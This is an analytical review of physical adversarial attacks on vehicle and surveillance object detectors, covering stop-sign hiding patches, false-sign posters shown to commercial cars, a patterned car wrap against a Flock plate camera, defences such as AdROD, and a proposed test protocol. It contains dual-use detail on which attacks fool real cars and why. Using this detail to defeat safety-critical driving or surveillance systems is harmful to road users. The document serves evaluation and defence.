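The defence still stopped more than half of the successful attacks, but the sign stayed hidden in about a quarter to a third of frames. The paper does not give the number of frames, but it can be inferred fairly well from the percentages. Those in the top row match 23, 7 and 11 frames out of 32, and those in the bottom row match 22, 9 and 10 out of 29. At 20 km/h and ten frames per second, 32 frames cover about 18 m of road. Each row therefore seems to come from one approach lasting about three seconds, and the difference between 21.9% and 34.4% is four frames.

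With so few frames, chance could account for some of the gap between the two outdoor tests, but several conditions also changed. The wide lens made the sign smaller in the image. If the detector worked on an image 640 pixels wide, a 75 cm sign would span only 26 pixels at 12 m. AdROD scrambles the image in blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, so fewer than seven blocks would fit across the sign, and the generated detectors might have struggled to recognise it even without a patch. A figure for a plain sign filmed with this camera would show whether they did, but Wu and colleagues don't give one.

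Delay explains some of AdROD-II's misses. AdROD-II starts the ensemble only after three missed frames, and at this speed and frame rate the vehicle covers 1.7 m in that time. Three frames are also about a tenth of the recording. But delay cannot explain the misses of AdROD-I, which is always on. The new patches may have been stronger, since Wu and colleagues computed them for this camera.

The private-road test may also have been the unusual one. The third-party figures for AdROD-I are close to its results on edited images of stop signs, where it cut the hiding ASR of a SysAdv patch from 73% to 20%. Someone deciding whether to rely on AdROD should probably expect similar results, and treat 2.5% as what it can achieve under favourable conditions.

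### False signs shown to commercial cars

Appearing attacks have done far better against commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a text-to-image model to generate pictures that a detector identifies as a road sign. The method, DiffSign, can start from a real sign and replace its text with something else, such as a robot. The team printed the pictures as 60 cm × 60 cm posters.

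They first filmed the posters outdoors from 0 to 30 m, at several angles and in three kinds of light, and ran YOLOv5 on the recordings. The table gives the per-frame attack success rate (ASR) for the appearing attack.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

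The stop sign lost almost half its effect at night, mostly at longer distances, while the speed limit sign's effect hardly changed, so testing only one sign would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

The team then drove two commercial cars past the posters on a sunny afternoon. One car does not recognise stop signs, so they used the 5 km/h limit for both cars and added a "Children Crossing" warning for the other car. They placed the posters in front of the car or off to the side and made ten runs in each situation. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away from the site to clear any sign from its memory.

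The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs, which probably means one failure in 30 or 40 runs. Ma and colleagues do not report the speed or light level for these drives and did not repeat them at night, so the table above is the only evidence about other lighting conditions.

The large gap between DiffSign and the hiding attacks (97% against 6.67%) may not be due only to the type of attack, because the two trials also used different attack methods, signs and possibly cars. An appearing attack does have a large advantage, since it needs only one detection. DiffSign's pictures also keep some of the features that detectors use to recognise a real sign, such as its shape and colours, which may be why they transfer so well. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

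Ma and colleagues also tested three patch-finding defences against their patterns, using YOLOv5 rather than the cars. The appearing ASR was still 83% with NAPGuard, 58% with SAC and 44% with NutNet. NutNet gave the lowest ASR, but with it the detector found only 4% of genuine signs, compared with 97% with NAPGuard. NutNet had reduced accuracy only slightly in tests on photographs of people, but a road sign is itself a flat, bright, printed pattern, so a defence trained to remove such patterns may remove signs too. Anyone fitting a patch defence to a car should test it on plain road signs before testing it on attacks.

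### The wrapped car and the Flock camera

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read licence plates and log passing vehicles, and many US police forces use them. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that computes patterns meant to stop surveillance software from recognising people and vehicles. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." The security company Bitdefender wrote that the camera had filmed the car but its detection software had logged nothing.

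Donut Media's video, described in a September article by Carscoops (2026), showed a different result. The camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only when its confidence is at least 75%, so the wrap could in principle succeed by lowering confidence below that level, even if the camera still detected the car. But a plate reader needs only one good frame as a car passes, so the camera can save a photograph during a moment when the pattern has no effect.

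The published accounts do not report the number of passes, distance, speed or light level, and they include no camera log. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that Swearingen's own material has little technical detail. The 75% threshold comes from Swearingen, not Flock, which does not appear to have responded publicly to the demonstration.

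Much of the coverage reports that Swearingen ran about 31 million tests and beat 11 open-source models. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) specifies that these tests were digital. Swearingen also told the magazine that patterns that beat one model often fail against several others, which fits the weak transfer to commercial cars. The project keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train models on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking the patterns.

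The available figures for clothing are second-hand. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research pages, reports that simulated garments hid people in 148 of 240 tests (62%) on a detector taken from a deployed camera's software. The project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, which is good practice, but the summary omits the black garment's score in those 240 tests. The figures don't cover the Yaris, and there is no good evidence yet that the wrap keeps a car out of Flock's records.

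A different attack on plate readers has better measurements but has not been tested on a deployed camera. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* describes a printed border that surrounds the plate without covering it. In white-box tests under the best conditions, the border lowered the accuracy of an open-source plate reader by 60%, and in 18% of cases it made the software read a plate number chosen by the attacker. Commercial AI coding agents implemented the whole attack, and the border costs under $100 to make, which suggests this kind of attack no longer requires much money or programming skill.

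### A full wrap photographed from the ground and the air

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, ran a more careful test of a wrapped car, although the car was parked. They covered a Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with a pattern computed against YOLOv3. They photographed it before and after wrapping, with the car facing each of four directions, from two distances on the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The 394 daytime photographs let them compare the real car with earlier results from a simulation and a 1:24 model. The table shows the share of cars missed with and without the pattern.

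| Detector | Simulation | Model car | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 29% → 60% | 32% → 20% | 4% → 17% |
| YOLOv8 | 29% → 63% | 40% → 47% | 5% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13% → 63% | 33% → 63% | 0% → 2.5% |

Di and colleagues describe the pattern's effect as weakening steadily from simulation to model car to real car. That holds for RT-DETR and YOLOv8, but YOLOv5 missed the model car less often with the pattern than without it. Results on the model car were also a poor guide to which detector was most at risk on the real car, since RT-DETR was the most affected on the model and the least affected on the real car.

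The detectors found the plain car much more easily in the real photographs than in the simulation, so the real test probably used easier views. The pattern had also changed, because Di and colleagues had computed it for a different car and had to stretch and trim it to fit the Peugeot, then enlarge it from model size with software that fills in missing detail. The windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered, and the detectors sometimes recognised the car from them. Any of these factors could explain the weaker effect, and the study does not separate their effects.

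Its evening test used 200 photographs taken between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car 7.6% of the time, compared with 17% by day. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the pattern. But SSD, another detector, never missed the wrapped car in the evening photographs, although by day it had missed even the plain car 14% of the time. The evening views were probably just easier. The test had no evening photographs of the plain car as a control, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the light.

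The drone test has the same gap. The team took 26 photographs from above with a small commercial drone, and four detectors labelled the wrapped car as things such as "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle". Di and colleagues argue that the wrap is more dangerous from above because the camera sees mostly patterned roof and no wheels. That is plausible, but they report no success rate and no overhead photographs of the plain car. Everyday photographs show few cars from directly above, so detectors trained on them might mislabel an unwrapped Peugeot too.

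The earlier drone trial by Du and colleagues is more informative because it compared the detector's scores with and without a patch. No drone trial of a defended detector appears to have been published.

### Which differences between live and laboratory results have been isolated?

The best-controlled comparison shows how much the attacks depend on knowing the detector. After the car trial, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reprinted the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors on stop signs, using detectors with known internals. The attacks hid the sign in an average of 64% of frames on the detectors they were designed for and 39% on six other detectors. Both tests used printed patterns in real light, so the 25-point drop comes mainly from transferring the attacks to different detectors.

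On the commercial cars, the attacks on stop signs succeeded in 17% of runs. (The overall rate was lower, at 6.67%, because every attack on speed limit signs failed.) Several differences could explain the further drop to 17%: the cars had different cameras and unknown detectors, they drove slowly, and the researchers counted whole runs instead of frames.

The same outdoor measurements show that the effect of distance on a patch is less straightforward. The table gives each attack's per-frame hiding ASR on the detector it was designed for.

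| Distance | Eykholt and colleagues | Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 42% | 85% | 89% |
| 5–10 m | 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 10–15 m | 24% | 82% | 14% |
| 15–20 m | 65% | 99% | 3% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Two of these attacks worked best beyond 20 m, whereas the patch in AdROD's private-road test had no effect beyond 12 m. FTE worked at the shortest and longest distances but almost never in between. Some of the long-range successes may be ordinary missed detections, since a small, distant sign is hard to detect even without a patch. Still, a tester cannot assume that patches are harmless beyond some fixed distance, or that a defence that works at 8 m will be needed only at that distance.

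Trials have partly separated the effect of light from the effects of distance and angle. Ma and colleagues filmed the same posters over the same distances and angles by day and at night. Their false stop sign was much less effective at night, but their false speed limit sign barely changed. Laboratory trials with printed patterns also gave conflicting results in dim light, so the effect of light seems to depend on the pattern and the camera. Nobody has measured this effect on a commercial car.

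Only AdROD's tests isolate the effect of a defence, because the same recordings were run through the detector with and without it. The commercial trials cannot show why a car displays a stop sign despite a patch. The car may have a defence, the pattern may not fool its detector, or the detector may have happened to recognise the sign in a single frame. A manufacturer could check whether a defence was responsible by replaying the drive with it switched off, but outside testers cannot do this because they see only the dashboard display.

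## When does a missed detection make the whole system fail?

A car can stop at a sign even if a patch hides the sign from its detector in most frames. Other software then combines detections from many frames and decides how the car responds. This software can defeat a hiding attack, but it can also prolong the effect of a brief false detection. A per-frame attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the tester also knows how the rest of the system works.

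### From one frame to the brakes

Driving systems usually wait for several detections before they act. In a simulated stopping test of AdROD, Wu and colleagues made the car brake only after it had detected a stop sign in at least three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. Suppose the window is five frames long and the frames are independent. A phantom sign reported in 5% of frames would meet this rule in about 0.1% of windows, and a real sign detected in 70% of frames would meet it in 81%. If a patch cut detections to 25% of frames, the real sign would meet the rule in only 9% of windows. Over ten separate windows (50 frames), however, it would have a 63% chance of meeting the rule at least once.

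A tracker then follows each object from frame to frame by predicting where it will appear next. It typically starts a track after several consecutive detections and deletes it after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives settings of four frames to start a track and six to delete it for Baidu Apollo, a widely used self-driving system. With those settings, a sign that is already tracked stays on the car's list of objects even if the detector misses it for five frames in a row.

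The planner decides whether to stop, and the controller applies the brakes. The distance the car needs follows from its speed and its deceleration:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

| Speed | Gentle braking, 3.4 m/s² | Hard braking, 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph | 36 m | 20 m |

If the car is too close to stop in time when it first detects the sign, it will overshoot. A hiding attack can therefore succeed by delaying detection. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) tested this in the CARLA simulator in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car approached a stop sign at 85 km/h and braked with constant force once it detected the sign. It stopped about 4 m before a plain sign but 10 m past an altered one.

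Their main remedy estimates the distance to the sign from the height of the detected box and brakes harder when the sign is close. With this and a second camera at the side, the car stopped from 85 km/h in about 2.7 seconds, an average deceleration of almost 9 m/s². That might not be possible on a wet road. They do not report how many runs they made.

### How long does a car remember a sign?

A track lasts a few seconds at most after the last detection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found that some commercial cars keep signs in memory for much longer. The researchers parked each of four cars, displayed a sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds, and hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past where it had been.

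A car that retained a speed limit sign would show it when passing the sign's location. A car that retained a stop sign would show it until passing that location, then clear it. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every run, even when the sign was displayed for 1 second and the wait was 60 seconds. The fourth, which recognises only stop signs, never retained it. Each combination was run three times.

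This is the evidence for spatial memorisation, but the experiment does not establish the minimum display time a car needs. The shortest display tested was one second, so the minimum could be half a second or a single frame. The cars were also stationary, and a moving car might need longer.

### Success over a whole approach

The same paper uses spatial memorisation to estimate the success rate for a whole run from per-frame rates. Let t be the shortest time in which a car can detect and store a sign, and v the car's speed. The car travels v × t in that time, and the approach is a series of stretches of this length.

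A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, because the car will remember the sign if it detects it in any of them. If the stretches are independent, the chance of this is the product of their success rates. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one stretch, so its chance is one minus the product of the failure rates. For two stretches with success rates of 80% and 50%, that gives:

hiding: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

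appearing: 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90%

Testers usually measure success in segments of a fixed length, such as 5 m, which seldom matches v × t. The paper adjusts for this with an exponent:

SysHA = h₁ᵏ × h₂ᵏ × … × hₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)ᵏ × (1 − a₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − aₙ)ᵏ

k = segment length ÷ (v × t)

SysHA and SysAA are the system-level success rates for hiding and appearing attacks. The h and a terms are the per-frame success rates in each segment, and k is the number of times the distance the car needs to store a sign fits into one segment. If that distance is 2.5 m, each 5 m segment gives the car two chances to store the sign, so k is 2 and each rate counts twice.

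When the hiding and appearing rates are equal in every segment, SysAA is at least as large as SysHA, because a hiding attack must succeed in every segment while an appearing attack needs to succeed in only one. The two are equal if there is only one segment. With five segments and a rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds in 3% of runs and appearing in 97%.

The paper states that this always holds, but it holds only if the sign is in view for at least the storage time t. If the sign is in view for only half that time and both rates are 50%, the formulas give 71% for hiding and 29% for appearing. Those figures mean little because the car would not have had time to store the sign.

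### A published case, worked through

The researchers applied SysHA to the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues, using YOLO v2, the detector the attack was designed for. The per-frame rates come from the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which also measured how often the detector missed a plain sign.

| Distance | Patched sign missed | Plain sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
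| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |

At 30 mph, SysHA for the patched sign is about 15% with a storage time of 1 second and about 2% with half a second, although the mean of 56.8% makes the attack look fairly effective. SysHA is the product of the six rates, 0.0065, raised to the power k. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 m in a second, so k is 5 ÷ 13.4, or 0.37, for a storage time of 1 second, and double that for half a second.

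Speed also matters, because a faster car has fewer chances to store the sign. With a storage time of 1 second, SysHA is about 11% at 25 mph and 20% at 35 mph. The paper reports 6.6%, averaged over three speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The formula alone gives about 5%. The paper's figure is probably higher because it averages the per-frame rates when a storage stretch covers several segments.

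The last column of the table shows a bigger problem with the mean. By the same calculation, the detector missed the plain sign in 49.6% of frames, so the patch added only about 7 percentage points. Beyond 10 m, the patch made no real difference. SysHA avoids this particular error because multiplying by 100% changes nothing. It gives 0% for the plain sign because the detector always found that sign within 10 m.

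SysHA can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues designed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the detector they were designed for, the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack, but its system-level rate was only 45%, compared with 88%. On six other detectors, the system-level rates were 12% for the hiding attack and 64% for the appearing attack.

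The average success rate of three hiding attacks on those six detectors was 39% per frame but only 12.6% at system level. The researchers therefore suggest that memorisation may be a major reason few attacks worked on commercial cars. It cannot be the only reason, because the car without memorisation also resisted every attack.

### Are the stretches really independent?

Both formulas assume that an attack's success in one stretch of road is unrelated to its success in the next. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 50% of runs in each of two stretches. If the results are independent, the patch hides the sign throughout both stretches in 25% of runs. That figure rises to 50% if the patch works in the same runs in both stretches, and falls to zero if it works in one half of the runs in the first stretch and the other half in the second.

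The assumption makes a large difference in the published case. At 30 mph, a storage time of 0.37 seconds makes each storage stretch 5 m long, and SysHA under the assumption is 0.65%. But if the patch works everywhere else in the runs where it works at 5–10 m, its weakest range, the true rate is 10%, 15 times as high.

Some dependence is likely, because the print, the camera and usually the light stay the same throughout a run. A patch that prints well or is in favourable light will probably do better at every distance. The all-or-nothing results on commercial cars also suggest that chance plays a small part. This dependence makes hiding attacks more dangerous than SysHA implies and appearing attacks less dangerous than SysAA implies.

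The formulas also treat the share of hidden frames in a stretch as the chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole stretch. For a car that can store a sign from a single frame, this is correct only if, on each run, the patch hides the sign in either all of the stretch's frames or none of them. If the hidden frames are spread evenly over all the runs, the patch never hides the sign for a whole stretch.

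### When do missed frames cause a missed stop?

A closed-loop test, in which the detector's output controls a simulated or real car, avoids some of these assumptions. Wang and colleagues ran one in 2023 to find out whether published hiding attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They printed five patched signs, filmed them on a road from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each target detector found them at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted stop-sign detections at the miss rates they had measured and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a braking controller.

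The car made ten runs for each attack at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and never crossed the stop line. The most effective attack, shown in the table above, had an average hiding ASR of 71% over distances up to 45 m. This is only slightly higher than the 66% of frames in which the detector missed a plain sign, averaged the same way.

One attack on YOLOv3 had an average success rate of 53% at hiding a sign, but it worked mainly at long range. The detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, so it was tracking the sign in time to brake.

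Avoiding violations also depended on braking hard. In another test at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, one of the published patterns made the car run the sign in 20% of runs when it braked at 3.4 m/s², but never when it braked at 6 m/s². A car that brakes gently has to start braking further from the sign, where the pattern was more effective.

Wang and colleagues then recomputed the patterns for the distances between where the detector first finds the sign and where the car must brake, a method they called SysAdv. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs, averaged over the attacks and speeds they compared. For one pattern aimed at YOLOv5, the average hiding ASR rose only from 41% to 62%, but violations at 35 mph rose from none of the ten runs to all ten. Wu and colleagues later used SysAdv to test AdROD.

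The simulated car had a tracker but no spatial memorisation, so it could not store a sign from a single frame. In that last example, the detector still found the sign in about 7% of frames between 20 and 25 m, just before the car had to brake. A car with spatial memorisation might well have stopped. On the other hand, deleting frames at random spreads the misses out. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes it easier for a tracker to lose a sign.

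The reassuring result for stop signs did not hold for pedestrians. The simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an existing T-shirt pattern in about 47% of runs, and one wearing a SysAdv version in 82%. The tests did not include a plain shirt for comparison, so some of these collisions might have happened without the patterns.

### Does a defence prevent missed stops?

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD in a closed loop using CARLA and the three-frame confirmation rule. The car approached a stop sign with a SysAdv patch at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h, and the software updated 20 times a second. They recorded whether the car stopped before the line, on or slightly beyond it, or missed the stop completely. With no patch, the car always stopped before the line.

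With the patch, the undefended car's performance worsened quickly as its speed increased. Matching the patch's brightness more closely to its surroundings weakened the attack, but even with a full match, the undefended car missed more than 10% of stops at 40 km/h. With either version of AdROD, the car missed no stops up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none with AdROD-I, which runs all the time, but missed a few with AdROD-II, which starts only after a tracked sign vanishes.

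AdROD-II left slightly more room before the line at 20–35 km/h because it followed the sign more steadily once triggered. At 40 km/h it left less room, because waiting for three missed frames used up more of the braking distance, and the sign was in view for fewer frames, which made it harder to establish a track.

The team also slowed the detector while the car's controls kept running at full speed. This test matters for AdROD-I, which runs at only 5.4 frames per second on a small vehicle computer. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed no stops with only five to ten updates a second, while AdROD-II missed more. At 30 km/h and below, both remained close to perfect.

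These results help interpret AdROD's weaker performance in the third-party vehicle test, where AdROD-II left the sign hidden in about 34% of frames. If those misses were scattered, a five-frame window would still confirm the sign about 75% of the time, and the approach contained about six such windows. But the car could still miss the stop if the misses were consecutive and fell just before the braking point. The simulation covered one kind of junction and one attack method, so it does not establish how often that would happen.

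### When memory helps the attacker

Spatial memorisation makes the system retain false signs as well as real ones. A confirmation rule rejects isolated false detections, but once a false sign passes the rule, the system retains it, which helps the attacker.

Defences therefore have to be much stronger against appearing attacks. Suppose there are five independent stretches and a defence cuts an attack's success rate in each from 90% to 50%. A hiding attack's success rate over the whole run falls from 59% to 3%, while an appearing attack's falls only from nearly 100% to 97%. To bring the appearing attack's success rate over the run below 10%, the defence would have to cut its success rate in each stretch to about 2%.

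If a pattern makes the detector misread one sign as another, the outcome depends on how the car's memory handles conflicting readings. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* points out that if the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at long range. If later readings replace earlier ones, a pattern that produces a false speed limit has to work close to the sign. The researchers did not test which rule the cars use.

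A car without such a memory may need to keep detecting the phantom before it reacts. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested this in CARLA with pedestrians whose shirts carried a picture of a red flower, altered to make a detector classify it as a stop sign. They used SimLingo, the only one of the 27 driving programs they tried that stopped properly at real stop signs.

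One pedestrian wearing the whole picture never made the car stop in ten runs, although the program reported more stop signs than when the pedestrian wore a plain shirt. Two stationary pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture, also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the car, which kept them in view, it stopped in five of ten runs. The researchers think that repeated false detections gradually slowed the car until it stopped.

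The effect of the adversarial pattern is less clear. A moving pair wearing the unaltered flower stopped the car in three of ten runs, and a pair in plain shirts did so in one. With so few runs, the differences between these results and the five stops could easily be due to chance. The difference between the moving and stationary pairs is less likely to be.

Other parts of a driving system can also overrule a fooled model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on simulated roads, meant to make three driving programs brake or steer wrongly. All three stopped in front of a patch designed for them. One of the programs did not stop for a patch of random noise, or for a patch computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting.

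The steering attacks failed against two of the programs, even though the patches changed the direction their models chose. One program ignored the model's direction if it differed too much from the GPS route. When the team switched off that rule, the car left its lane. The other program still followed the road with its GPS rule off, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the error. A GPS route can be used to detect a sudden wrong turn, but it has no information that could show a reason to stop is false.

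### Systems with no memory

Some systems act on each image separately, without filtering out or prolonging a brief error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tests small robot cars that work this way. A network processes the lower half of each camera frame and outputs a point on the track to aim for, which the software converts directly into a steering command.

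Most of their attacks altered data inside the car's software. The one physical attack projected false lane lines onto the track. Each of the ten runs had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack. During the attack, the steering command differed from its normal average by 0.274 on the car's own scale, compared with 0.018 without an attack. The cars moved at only 1–2 m/s, and the team did not measure whether they left the track. The false lines were ordinary lane markings rather than an adversarial pattern, so better recognition of such patterns would not necessarily have helped.

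Software that searches stored surveillance photographs for people may also process each image separately. The per-image hiding ASR is the right measure if the aim is to find the person in one particular photograph, and a pattern with an ASR of 90% will usually succeed. But if the aim is to find out whether the person appears anywhere in 20 photographs, one detection is enough, so the pattern has to work in all 20. That would happen only 12% of the time if the images were independent. If they were nearly identical photographs from one camera, the chance of missing the person in all of them could be close to 90%.

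## What would a realistic test require?

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a defended detector needs to know how often the whole system fails under attack in the conditions where it will be used. Each published test covers only part of this. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* noted that nobody had demonstrated a physical attack that worked when surroundings, lighting and geometry all changed, unless the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

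Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list what a standard protocol for vehicle vision should specify, including the model, the disturbances and their severity, the attacker's knowledge and access, the defences, and the number of trials. They leave the numbers open because the right ones depend on the system. One example of such a system is a car that has to stop at signs in towns and uses a patch-removing defence.

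### Define the use and the failure first

The tester first writes down the conditions in which the car will operate, known as its operational design domain. These might be town roads at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Any condition in this domain that goes untested remains a risk, while results from outside it are of little use.

The tester then defines failure for the whole system. For a hiding attack, the car fails if it crosses the stop line without stopping. For an appearing attack, it fails if it brakes for a sign that is not there. For a roadside plate reader, failure could mean not recording a passing car.

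Testers also have to set the pass mark before they see the results, or they may be tempted to fit it to them. Even a requirement that hiding attacks succeed in fewer than 5% of runs under every combination of conditions would be lenient. If 1,000 of these cars passed one patched sign each day, a 5% rate would mean 50 missed stops a day.

### Choose the conditions

| Condition | What to vary | What to record |
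|---|---|---|
| Distance | The whole approach, from before the car can detect a plain sign | Metres, and the sign's width in pixels at the detector's input |
| Horizontal angle | Signs on both sides, turned towards and away from the road | Angle in each frame |
| Vertical angle | Sign height, camera height and slope | Angle in each frame |
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, and night with headlights | Lux at the sign, and the direction of the main light |
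| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, and a wet or dirty lens | Rainfall and visibility |
| Speed | The full range in use | Speed and frame rate |
| Camera | Every camera and lens in the product | Exposure settings and software version |
| Printing | Several copies, on matt, glossy and reflective material | Printer, material and age of the print |
| Placement | Size, position and tilt of the pattern | Share of the sign covered |

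Testing different distances requires no extra runs, because each run passes through the whole range. The test should record the light's direction as well as its lux reading, since a sign lit from behind looks very different from one lit from the front. Some attacks also work only in one kind of light. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches, made by Tsuruoka and colleagues, that make a sign-recognition system err when headlights shine on them at night but have no effect by day. A car vulnerable to this attack would therefore pass a test run only in daylight.

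The right camera settings depend on the purpose of the test. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, who tried to hide a vase behind small patches, fixed the exposure, white balance and focus so that only the conditions under study would change. That suits a laboratory comparison of patches. A test of a product should leave these settings on automatic if they are automatic in normal use, because the camera's adjustments may help either the attack or the defence.

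Testers should also be careful about applying a result to products they did not test. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* estimates that its trial of four cars represents at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models may have different cameras or software, so the true share could be much lower.

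The same trial did control for map data, an easily forgotten factor. The team put its signs on a rooftop car park, where no map would show a stop sign or speed limit, so a car that displayed a sign there must have detected it.

### Run plain objects and harmless patterns too

A realistic test needs runs with an unmodified object in every condition, because a detector can fail without an attack. Gupta and Passerone ran a classifier on one photograph of a car with artificial weather added. It labelled the scene a geyser when they added snow and a trailer truck when they added fog, though this is only one picture and an old model.

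Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero built such controls into a score. For each condition, they took the share of frames in which the detector found the vase without a patch and subtracted the share in which it found the vase with the patch. They averaged the differences over 20 combinations of distance, bulb and position. A score of 1 means the detector always found the vase without a patch and never found it with the patch.

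| Object in front of the vase | Score |
|---|---|
| Best computed patch | 0.54 |
| Second computed patch | 0.42 |
| Plain white square | 0.24 |
| Third computed patch | 0.14 |

The white square produced 45% of the best patch's effect, so much of that effect may come from covering the vase rather than from the pattern.

The score can also go below zero. With the vase 2.5 cm behind the sheet and lit by an LED bulb, the detector missed the bare vase in all 500 frames but found it in all 500 with the white square in the centre. Averaging hides such cases. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the patch is weak or that the detector was already failing, so a tester should report both detection rates as well as the difference.

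Useful controls for the stop signs would be a plain sign, a sign with a blank patch, and a sign with a scrambled patch. The tester makes the scrambled patch by cutting the attack pattern into tiles and shuffling them, which keeps its colours and most of its contrast. If the scrambled patch hides the sign as often as the original patch does, the computed pattern adds nothing.

A realistic test also needs harmless objects, such as advertisements, graffiti and ordinary stickers, to check that the defence does not erase real signs. This check would have revealed NutNet's removal of most genuine road signs in one test.

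Testers can measure false alarms in ordinary driving. If false stops happen at random, once per 1,000 km on average, a car has about a 5% chance of covering 3,000 km without one. If a car covers that distance without a false stop, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 km.

### Include attacks made for the defence

The ten patterns in the example could consist of four published ones, four computed against the complete defended system, and two large ones that cover most of the sign. The tester should state what each attacker knew, how many times the attacker could query the system, and how much computing time the search for a pattern used.

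Each pattern also needs runs with the defence switched off, to show that the pattern can fool the undefended system. A manufacturer can avoid some of this driving by replaying recorded approaches. Replay is valid only until the system would act differently with the defence on than with it off, because a car that brakes earlier would record different images from then on.

### How many runs?

Suppose an attack's true success rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails in all n runs is:

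(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For three runs, (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives 1 − p = 0.37, so the upper limit is 63%.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The trial on commercial cars used three runs per combination. Its paper argues that nobody can compute statistical significance for a single combination, because all three runs had the same outcome and the variance was zero. That is true of tests that divide by the variance, but the calculation above does not need the variance. The paper also argues that more runs would probably not have changed the results. That may be true, but three runs are too few to show it. Three runs were still an improvement on earlier tests of commercial cars, which tried each attack only once.

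A single success raises the number of runs needed. To bound the rate below 5%, the tester needs 93 runs if one is a success and 124 if two are. Requiring no successes in 59 runs will also reject many good systems, because a system with a true rate of 1%, well within the pass mark, has a 45% chance of at least one success in 59 runs. The tester should decide beforehand whether a single success fails the car or leads to more runs.

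Now let the test cover seven angles, four light levels and ten patterns:

7 × 4 × 10 = 280 combinations

280 × 59 = 16,520 runs

The commercial trial took over two hours to make 42 runs with one car, or about three minutes per run. At that pace, 16,520 runs would take almost 800 hours, or more than 260 sessions as long as the trial's three-hour afternoon window. That total covers only one car model, with weather, speed and printing held constant. Testing three kinds of weather, two speeds and three prints would multiply it by 18, to 297,360 runs. The plain sign and every harmless pattern would each add 28 combinations.

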